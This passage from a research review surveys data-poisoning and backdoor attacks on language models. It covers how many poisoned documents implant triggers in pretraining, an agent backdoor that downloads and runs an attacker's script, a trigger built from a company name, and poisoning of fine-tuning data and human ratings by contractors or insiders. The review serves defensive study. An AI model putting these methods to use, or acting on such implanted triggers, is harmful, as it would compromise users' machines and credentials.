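| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
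| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

This is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is not a fixed percentage of the training data. Poisoning the smallest model took more than 100 documents. If the number grew in proportion to the data, the largest model would have taken more than 2,000, but it took at most 250.

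The experiment is weaker evidence that the number is exactly constant, because the researchers tried only three counts. The true threshold for each model lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it could rise with model size within that range. The smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion, a factor of 43, while the number of documents needed can have grown by a factor of 2.5 at most. If that number grows as a power of the amount of training data, the exponent is at most log 2.5 / log 43, or about 0.24. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in data would roughly triple the number of documents needed, which would give developers little protection.

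The two studies also agree more closely when the poison is measured in tokens rather than as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with a million tokens of gibberish poison but not with 100,000, and the later study's attack worked with 420,000.

### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started from a half-trained version of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate versions, instead of pretraining new models. They resumed its training with poison mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on by that point, and the amount of clean text between them made little difference.

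How the poisoned examples were grouped did matter somewhat. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments, so ten poisoned examples spread over ten batches would have more effect than ten in one batch. An attacker who plants documents on the web would seldom get many into the same batch, so the grouping probably matters little in practice.

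In a further test, the researchers fed batches made up entirely of poison to versions of Pythia saved early, midway and near the end of its original training. All three learned the backdoor within about four batches, though the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned ones. Packing poison this tightly is inefficient, but the result shows that the figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison.

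Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training the model on clean text only. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they tested only three mixtures, too few to show a pattern. In a run that started near the end of Pythia's training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, fast at first and then increasingly slow. Right after the poisoning, the model also sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped these false alarms while the backdoor remained, which would help an attacker because users would be less likely to discover it by accident.

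For fine-tuning, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, and taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The training data contained harmless questions with normal answers, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. They increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They also fitted an equation to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

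> attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

With no poison, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is close to zero. As β grows, the exponent rises towards zero and the success rate approaches 0.86. Solving for β shows that going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires only three or four more poisoned examples. A computer search picked this equation from many simple candidates, and the researchers warn that a slightly different range of data could have produced another one. The equation summarises these runs but is a poor basis for predicting much larger ones.

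GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the German backdoor to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose the learning rate and usually doesn't know it.

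The order of the data also mattered in fine-tuning. When all the poison came first, enough clean examples afterwards cut the Llama backdoor's success rate to almost zero. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples, but it mostly failed when the learning rate declined over the run, as it does in many training schedules. Mixing the poison evenly through the data worked best, which is what happens when a developer shuffles a dataset without knowing that some of it is poisoned.

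### Why the number could matter more than the share

In the spam filter example, clean messages couldn't dilute the poison because none of them contained the rare word. Similarly, if a language model's trigger appears only in poisoned documents, training on clean ones may not directly correct the model's response to it. But a neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training on unrelated text can still erode the backdoor, as it did in Pythia.

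A constructed calculation shows how these two effects combine. Let each poisoned document strengthen the backdoor by an amount η, and let each clean document weaken it by a small fraction δ. If k poisoned documents are spread evenly among N clean ones, the strength S of the backdoor at the end of training is

> S = ηk · (1 − e^(−δN)) / (δN)

If the model forgets slowly, so that δN is well below 1, the last factor is close to 1 and S is about ηk, so the outcome depends on the number of poisoned documents. If δN is far above 1, the model has forgotten all but the latest poison, and S is about (η/δ) · (k/N), which depends only on the poisoned share of the data. The results from 600 million to 13 billion parameters look like slow forgetting. A long enough training run might reach the other case, but the formula assumes a steady rate of forgetting and Pythia's slowed over time, so the change would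 probably come later than the formula implies.

Model size may also matter, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that this could offset any dilution by the extra clean data. The two effects are hard to separate where model size and training data increased together. But quadrupling the clean data alone made little difference in the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, so there may have been little dilution to offset.

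Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron mathematically. They calculate how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) for an attack to succeed when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. A linear model can only pick up the average shift that the trigger causes, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so with a hundredth of the poison the trigger must be ten times as strong. A neuron that can also learn a new feature from the data turns that feature into a trigger detector. The required strength is then proportional to π^(−1/4), so with a hundredth of the poison the trigger need only be about 3.2 times as strong. Their experiments with small image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn features.

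This helps explain why very little poison can be enough, but not why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. In the theory, an attacker who keeps the same number of examples while the dataset grows a hundredfold needs a stronger trigger. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and didn't need a stronger one. Their models were also far more complicated than the single neuron in the theory, so Seddik and Seddik say only that their mechanism is consistent with the large experiment.

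### Behaviours that need more than 250 examples

Later work on fine-tuning supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the specific figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, to leak the user's credentials once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It never reached that rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it rarely came close with 750 or fewer. Installation became common from about 1,000.

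The attack's success showed no steady trend with the poison's share of the data, and below this threshold the attack failed even when almost half of the examples were poisoned. The evidence that extra clean data gives no protection is weaker here than in the Llama runs, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold instead of a hundredfold. Results near the threshold also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples but different random seeds ended with almost identical training loss, yet the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

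Clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden in these runs. Among the models that had learned the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The other 20 had learned the bad behaviour but did not limit it to requests containing the trigger.

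Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even help a backdoor to form. Some small sets of poisoned examples failed to teach a model the backdoor when used alone, but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The researchers' explanation is that the poison alone is ambiguous. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't tell whether the trigger, the task or the format calls for that behaviour. Clean examples share the task and format but lack the trigger, so they show the model that the behaviour depends on the trigger. A developer who adds clean data of the same kind to dilute suspected poison could therefore strengthen the attack.

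These results don't show how many documents an attacker would need to plant a dangerous behaviour in one of today's largest models during pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues against applying the 250-document result to that case, because producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data and a 13-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison. The agent experiment suggests that they do, but it used fine-tuning and a different model, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable.

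Souly and colleagues also trained their models on relatively little text, 20 tokens per parameter and at most 40. The full OLMo dataset has about 2 trillion tokens, which is nearly 300 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the number of poisoned documents is decisive because models forget them slowly, a model trained for this much longer would be a harder test. They also didn't put the models they had pretrained from scratch through post-training, so those results can't show whether the backdoor would survive in a finished assistant.

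The experiment also began with the poison already in the training data. Random characters are among the easiest things for a filter to catch, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity filter might remove this kind of poison. The poisoned documents were also much longer than the comments that Graf and colleagues tested, which were about 50 tokens each. Two hundred and fifty such comments contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the poison in the original experiment. Because all the poisoned documents followed one recipe, the experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of documents or the number of poisoned tokens. If it depends on the number of tokens, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the finished dataset.

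### When the share does matter

Without a trigger, the effect of poison may depend on its share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned documents. In the experiment with rival companies, the smallest and largest models shifted about equally at the highest poison rate, though the largest received far more poison. Ordinary text also mentions Boeing and Airbus, so clean data can counteract this poison, which it can't do when the poison relies on a secret trigger. But at the lowest poison rate the shift grew with model size, so the evidence is mixed.

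For general damage to a model, the poison rate is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text containing gibberish or language-switching poison, and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. They didn't ask whether the backdoor worked. They measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. If ε is the poison rate and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, their results roughly fit a power law:

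> Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The constant C scales the damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows with the poison rate. Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training length.

A fractional exponent is surprising because a simple argument predicts 2. Picture the clean loss as a bowl, with the trained model at the bottom. In one dimension, let the loss be hθ²/2, where θ is the distance of the weight from its best value and h is the steepness of the bowl. Poison pulls on the weight with a force g, in proportion to the poison rate. For small ε, the weight settles where the two forces balance, at a distance of about εg/h from the bottom. Putting that distance into the loss gives

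> extra loss ≈ ε²g² / (2h)

The bottom of a bowl is almost flat, so a small push raises the loss very little, and half the poison does a quarter of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of weights. If the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum, the damage can contain only whole-number powers of ε, normally starting with the square.

Real training usually stops before the model reaches the bottom of the bowl. On the side, a small push changes the loss in proportion to the size of the push, which would give an exponent of 1. That is still a whole number, so stopping early can't by itself explain the fractional exponents.

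The explanation that Halder and colleagues propose is that the bowl is extremely flat in many directions. The model learns slowly along these directions, and a weak pull from the poison can eventually carry it a long way. As training continues, the error left from unlearned clean data shrinks as T^(−β), where T is the training time, while the influence of the poison grows as εT^γ. The two balance at a time that depends on the poison rate, and at that time the damage follows a power law with exponent

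> a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β is twice γ, for example, the exponent is 4/3. The researchers proved fractional exponents in a much simpler model that they could solve exactly, and measurements on one 168-million-parameter language model support the idea of many nearly flat directions. Applying the result to real pretraining requires assumptions they could not prove, including that their training runs were about as long as this balancing time. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and caution that the law may not hold at very low rates.

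If it does hold there, adding clean data protects a model against general damage much better than against a backdoor. From the 600-million-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one, the 250 documents' share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22. The general damage would fall by the same factor with an exponent of 1, or by a factor of about 60 with an exponent of 4/3, but in both cases the backdoor would still work. As the dataset grows, a developer who checks only how well the model predicts ordinary text would therefore be less likely to notice the poison.

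## A backdoor that survives the making of an agent

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor like the one in their 250-document experiment would survive post-training, and suggested that later work look at agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes up both points. The researchers, all from Anthropic or its fellows programme, asked whether poisoning the pretraining data alone can make a finished command-line agent run an attacker's command.

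Earlier agent backdoors relied on access to a stage after pretraining. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), for example, describes one attack in which the attacker plants hostile content in the environment where a developer's agent collects its training examples. In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker can only get text into the pretraining data, and doesn't know the model's architecture, how the developer will train it afterwards or what format its conversations will take. The attacker wants the agent to download a script from a certain web address and run it whenever the trigger appears. Since they can replace the script at any time, they can decide what happens on the victim's machine long after training has ended.

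### From web text to a working agent

The researchers used the open Qwen3 design to train three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, with poison making up 0.1% or less. Another language model wrote the poisoned documents on thousands of technical topics and in many styles. For the more successful kind of poison, 0.1% came to about half a million documents of roughly 200 tokens each.

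Post-training used only clean data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, nearly half about using a terminal. They then trained it on about 9,400 pairs of answers to favour the safer one in each pair. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks whose results a program could check. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, they ran every combination of model size, trigger and kind of poison with three random seeds.

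None of this removed the backdoor. In its most successful version, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command for 92.0% of test requests after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After pretraining alone, the rate averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between seeds. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the pretrained model not yet having learned to respond in the agent's format, which clean fine-tuning then taught it. A developer who tested for this behaviour before post-training could easily have missed it.

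Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor at every stage. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After all the training, the models with the more successful poison got the opening of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Clean models never produced the attacker's command.

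### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

Earlier work on poisoning chatbots had mostly used demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded as the attacker wished. Hu and colleagues also tested demonstrations, using 32 publicly known conversation formats but not the one their own agent would use. They compared these with documents that state in ordinary prose that a certain command should be used in a certain circumstance. These documents might look like changelogs, forum answers or pages of technical documentation, with the rule mentioned in passing.

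The prose worked far better than the demonstrations. In the largest model, the prose produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of requests with the easier trigger and 10.5% with the harder one, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for the demonstrations.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations then overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a fact about the world, which clean examples of tool use never contradict. Other work makes this plausible. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training a model on documents that only discuss its tendency to game its tests can make it do so more, or less. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, implants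 what they regard as genuine beliefs. But the agent experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The prose came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so part of the prose's advantage may be due to its greater variety.

Prose is also harder to screen for. A filter can search a transcript for its speaker labels, but a developer who wants an agent that understands computers can't throw out changelogs and technical documentation. Hu and colleagues conclude that their poison has few features a filter could detect, but they didn't test any filters. Their documents did all contain the attacker's web address. An unfamiliar address that appears in half a million documents, always in a command that downloads and runs something, is fairly conspicuous, though much less so in 2,500 documents.

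### A trigger that the victim supplies

A conventional trigger is a string so rare that nobody types it by accident, so the attacker has to get it in front of the agent, for instance by putting it on a web page that the agent will read. Hu and colleagues tested such a string by placing it in a support ticket, chat message or log extract attached to a harmless shell task.

Their alternative trigger was any file path that contains the name of a particular company. On that company's own computers, such paths come up in everyday work. The attacker needs no access to the machine and doesn't have to send the agent anything, because the user supplies the trigger by asking for help with their own files. The exact path made little difference. After fine-tuning, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.2% of the time with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% with paths the model had never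 seen.

A trigger like a company's name is difficult to screen for both before and after training. It doesn't stand out in a training set as a rare string would, because it also appears in many innocent documents. After training, a developer who had found a rare string could block it from the agent's input, but an agent that refused every path containing its owner's name would be of little use.

The ordinary trigger's lead over the rare one, 92.7% against 10.5%, is probably exaggerated because the researchers tested them on different kinds of request. The ordinary trigger appeared in setup requests, and the paper's example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request, so the backdoor only had to change where the script came from. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything,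 so the backdoor had to make the agent do something unrelated to its task.

When the researchers removed the rare trigger from its test tasks, models poisoned with prose produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They describe no similar test for the ordinary trigger, which would use the same setup requests but name a different company. Models poisoned with the ordinary trigger did not produce the command on 300 everyday shell requests, but this doesn't show how much they respond to the company's name and how much to any request for a setup script.

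### What counts as a success

For all the success rates so far, the researchers gave each model about 1,000 test requests, had it answer each one 32 times, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable when a whole company uses the agent every day, but less so when the attacker has one chance to reach one person. The appendix gives the share of single attempts that succeeded. The table shows both measures for the prose poison after all stages of training, with the range across the three seeds in brackets.

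| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

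The largest model produced the command in about half of attempts with the ordinary trigger and in fewer than one in fifty with the rare trigger.

Comparing the two measures also shows how unevenly the backdoor works. One of the largest models responded to the rare trigger in 4.0% of single attempts. If every request had the same 4.0% chance, about 73% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts:

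> 1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 0.73

The measured figure for that model was 20.0%, so the successes were concentrated in a fifth of the requests. Those requests produced the command about one time in five, and the others never did. An attacker who knew which requests worked would succeed much more often than average.

The researchers counted the commands that the agent wrote but did not run them. A second language model judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands for the ordinary trigger, and 93.7% for the rare one, would have worked as written. A real agent might still need the user's approval before running them.

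### How little poison is enough?

An attacker would have to post about 13 million web comments to place half a million documents, going by Graf and colleagues' estimate of how many comments end up in training data, and the comments would have to be longer than the ones Graf's team tested. Hu and colleagues therefore tried smaller amounts, using the rare trigger in the largest model. With the full 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data, the comparison model's success rate was 20.0%. With 50,000 documents, or 0.01%, it fell to 0.8%, and with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, it was 1.4%.

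The last two figures come from one run each, and the researchers attribute the apparent rise to chance. The 1.4% means the command appeared at least once for about 14 of 1,000 requests, and in roughly 22 of 32,000 answers. It never appeared on the same requests without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor survived, but it had almost stopped working as a practical attack.

The ordinary trigger is the more worrying of the two, and much less is known about how well it works with less poison. With 2,500 documents it failed completely in the two smaller models by the end of training, and with 250 it failed in all three. Hu and colleagues report no results for the largest model between 250 documents and the full half million, so the amount of poison needed to get close to 92.7% could be almost anywhere in that range.

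These failures are consistent with the earlier result that 250 documents are enough for gibberish. The documents here teach a harder behaviour, and 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poisoned tokens in the gibberish experiment. The run with 2,500 documents is closer to that experiment in token count.

### Does scale make the threat worse?

The attack's average success rose with model size for both triggers whenever the prose poison made up 0.1% of the data. With the ordinary trigger, the attack was more successful on every one of the largest models than on any of the middle-sized ones, though results for the smallest and middle-sized models overlapped. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as those tested, and they warn that further scaling may increase the vulnerability.

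However, the main experiment varied only the size of the model and used the same amount of text and poison for all three sizes. Like Zhang and colleagues' earlier study, it therefore can't show whether a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough as models and their training data grow together. The smallest model was also trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25, so the models differed in how thoroughly they had been trained for their size.

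A few additional runs did increase the training data along with the model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, success was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. Success didn't rise steadily, but each figure comes from a single run, so this isn't good evidence against a steady rise. Chance clearly matters a great deal, since the 20.8% is about five times the average for the same model size in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents.

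Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in their experiment with rival companies, where larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Graf and colleagues' larger models also read more text, and their sizes overlap only with the bottom of Hu and colleagues' range.
- Their poison had no trigger, so ordinary web text could counteract it.
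- They measured which of two prepared sentences a model found more probable, which even a tiny model can do. An agent has to write a complete working command, so part of the rise with size may simply reflect greater skill.
- Their post-training consisted of fine-tuning alone. This probably matters least, because in the agent experiment preference training and reinforcement learning changed little.

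The missing trigger seems the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. One of Graf and colleagues' results also fits poorly with the idea that stated facts last longer than demonstrations. Their plain, unlabelled claims still raised the smallest model's score by 9.0 points after fine-tuning but had no effect on the largest.

Evidence from fine-tuning is also mixed. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple backdoor planted during fine-tuning took hold reliably only in the smallest of three models, which had 500 million parameters. Further clean training reduced it to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter model. Optimised triggers lasted much better. These backdoors were planted at a later stage than Hu and colleagues', so they may behave differently, but they show that larger models don't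 always retain backdoors better.

Settling the question would take a larger experiment that keeps the number of poisoned documents fixed while both model and data grow, with several seeds and full post-training. Few groups can afford this. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and see what happens to them. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a similar step for a family of open English and French models. Its developers added triggers to the pretraining data that make a model switch language, so that others can study them.

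### A trigger that never appears in the data

Hu and colleagues' poison at least contained the company name and the command. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a secret prompt and a secret response in language models without putting either sequence in the training data. Their purpose was defensive, since an owner who adds the poison before publishing the dataset can later check whether someone's model has learned the secret.

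The method relies on the fact that every training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. Let g(s) be the push that the secret prompt and response would give if the model trained on them, and g(x) the push from some other text x. The researchers look for an x that maximises

> cos(g(s), g(x))

which is highest when the two pushes point the same way. A model that trains on x then moves roughly as if it had seen the secret. Since words can't change by small steps as pixels can, the researchers first let each position in x be a weighted mixture of tokens, adjusted the weights, and then drew actual tokens from the result.

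The tests covered models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, there was about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of matching the secrets so well without having seen the dataset. That is overwhelming proof that the model had trained on the dataset, but it doesn't mean the model recited the secret. The test measures only whether each correct token is among the model's most likely guesses, up to the top 20 out of a vocabulary of about 49,000. An attacker who wants an agent to run a command needs each correct token to be the model's first guess.

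The method has other limits as an attack. Whoever crafts the poison must first train a similar model, which the researchers assume splits text into tokens exactly as the victim's does. The poison is a jumble of words, and a standard quality classifier rejected every piece of it. The researchers also didn't put their models through post-training. For now, the result mainly matters to defenders who plan to search their training data for a suspected trigger, since finding nothing wouldn't prove that the model is clean.

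### Stopping the command instead of the poison

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and screen their data, but they doubt this can be enough, because so little poison is needed that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Their own figures for the rare trigger are more encouraging. Cutting the poison by 90% lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%, so even a mediocre filter might have made the attack nearly useless. The runs that would show whether the same holds for the ordinary trigger are missing.

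Hu and colleagues put more faith in controlling what the agent can do. Whatever the trigger looks like, the attack succeeds only if the agent runs a particular command, and the operator can intervene at that point. The agent can work in an isolated environment with few permissions, ask a person before it does anything risky, or have a separate classifier check its commands before they run. Microsoft gives similar advice after its researchers planted an agent backdoor by editing a model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Hu and colleagues didn't test any of these measures against their own models.

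Such controls are well suited to stopping this attack because its command is always the same and looks risky. The researchers say they haven't shown that poisoning can plant anything more flexible, such as a command that adapts to the machine or a subtle flaw that a coding agent writes into each program it edits. A subtle flaw would be much harder to stop when the agent acts, because the user asked it to write code. The researchers also don't know how the backdoor would be affected by the stage many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, which uses a larger proportion of high-quality text.

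## Poison in fine-tuning data, human ratings and model-written text

Post-training data is harder for outsiders to tamper with than web data, because developers choose most of it. But some of it still comes from outsiders, and each contribution has more influence because the datasets are small. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into its website. Google trained FLAN-PaLM on more than a thousand public datasets, and Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, invited anyone to submit new ones.

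### A hundred instruction examples

These three cases come from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which tested what a malicious contributor could do. The researchers fine-tuned T5, an open language model, on ten classification tasks with about 500 examples each. In half of the tasks the model judged whether a text was favourable, and in the other half whether it was toxic. The researchers spread the poisoned examples over five of the tasks to try to make the model treat any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive. They then tested it on negative texts containing the character's name, from thirteen tasks it had never trained on.

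A 3-billion-parameter model trained on data that included 100 wrongly labelled examples, about 2% of the total, classified 92.8% of these negative texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. When every poisoned example had to be correctly labelled, 100 examples produced an error rate of 55.6% and 400 produced 77.6%.

To choose effective poison, the researchers imagined a much simpler model, which adds up a weight for each phrase in a text and calls the text positive if the total is high. Let x be the number of times the name appears and s the total for the whole text. A training step on that text, with the label "positive", raises the weight of the name in proportion to

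> x / (1 + e^s)

This effect is largest when the name appears often and the rest of the text sounds negative, because the model then has a large error to correct and much of the correction applies to the name. An attacker who controls the labels can therefore use hostile texts labelled as positive, but one who needs correct labels is limited to mildly positive texts. These produce smaller errors, which probably explains the lower success rate.

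Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the name appeared. They trained it on 756 tasks and always used 756 poisoned examples, but varied how many tasks these came from. When the examples all came from two tasks, inserting the name into test questions lowered the model's score by 10.6 points on average, slightly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. When they came from 36 tasks, the score fell by between 42.9 and 46.0 points. A contributor who supplies one task to a public collection would therefore do little damage, but someone who can edit many of the tasks could do a lot.

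The models learned the poison more slowly than the real tasks. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. These were small models by today's standards, and most of the answers were one-word labels. But Souly and colleagues later needed a similar number of examples to plant a backdoor in newer assistants, which suggests that the result wasn't specific to T5.

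### A contractor who rates answers

Developers also train assistants on human ratings of the assistants' answers, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A worker writes a prompt, the model gives two answers, and the worker picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which learns to score the preferred answer higher. The assistant then answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

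In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker who is one of the workers rating a model's answers. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each and picks the more harmful answer. If this works, the finished assistant refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with anyone who adds the word. Developers could not prevent this by filtering out harmful prompts, because they collect such prompts on purpose to teach the assistant to refuse.

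The researchers simulated the attack on an open Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapped their preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher.

| Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
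| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When 0.5% of the comparisons (212) were poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not if the trigger was present. But the backdoor did not appear in the finished assistant until about 5% (roughly 2,100) were poisoned.

The gap exists partly because the attacker has much less control in the second stage. The reward model learns directly from the attacker's choices, but during reinforcement learning the assistant writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker contributes only the prompts. The assistant has to produce a harmful answer before it can be rewarded for it, and at a poison rate of 0.5% only one practice prompt in 200 contains the trigger.

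It also matters how strongly the reward model prefers the harmful answer, which the accuracy figures don't show. Reinforcement learning of this kind includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training continued until it struck the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of a harmful answer against a harmless one would become

> new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores and β is the weight of the penalty. In a constructed example, an assistant starts out giving a harmful answer to 1% of triggered prompts. If Δ equals β, the figure rises to only about 2.7%. If Δ is five times β, it rises to about 60%. The reward model is wrong in both cases, so both lower its accuracy equally. Rando and Tramèr found that more poison made the reward model more confident in its wrong choices and gave the assistant more triggered prompts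 to practise on. They also suggest that the method tolerates some bad ratings because honest workers often disagree.

The attack worked with only 3% poison when the assistant was trained on the prompts twice, although less well than with 5%. It also worked at 3% when all the poison concerned a single topic, but the backdoor then had little effect on other topics.

The attack depends on the developer having the same worker write the prompt and rate the answers, leaving the ratings unchecked, and reusing the workers' prompts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's published procedure, which the researchers copied, met these conditions. If one worker wrote the prompts and another rated the answers, the attacker would need an accomplice or a lot of luck.

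Rando and Tramèr concede that poisoning 5% of the comparisons may be impractical. One contractor among hundreds would struggle to supply 2,100 comparisons unnoticed, and might not always be offered a harmful answer to choose. An employee of the developer or the labelling company who can edit the stored ratings has neither problem. The simulation is closer to this insider's attack than to a contractor's, because the researchers altered finished records rather than rating new answers. An insider can go from 0.5% to 5% by changing more rows, so the high threshold offers little protection unless the company keeps an independent record of the original ratings.

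### Do larger models learn the poison faster?

Early evidence was mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. When Wan and colleagues tried to change how models judged a name, 100 poisoned examples misled a 3-billion-parameter model more than twice as often as one with 770 million. When they tried to make models fail at every task, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most robust. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

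Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, carried out a larger comparison with 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned, and tried three kinds of poison:

- answers that comply with harmful requests, as a customer might add to remove a model's safety training
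- one-sided answers about a politician, which a developer might include by accident
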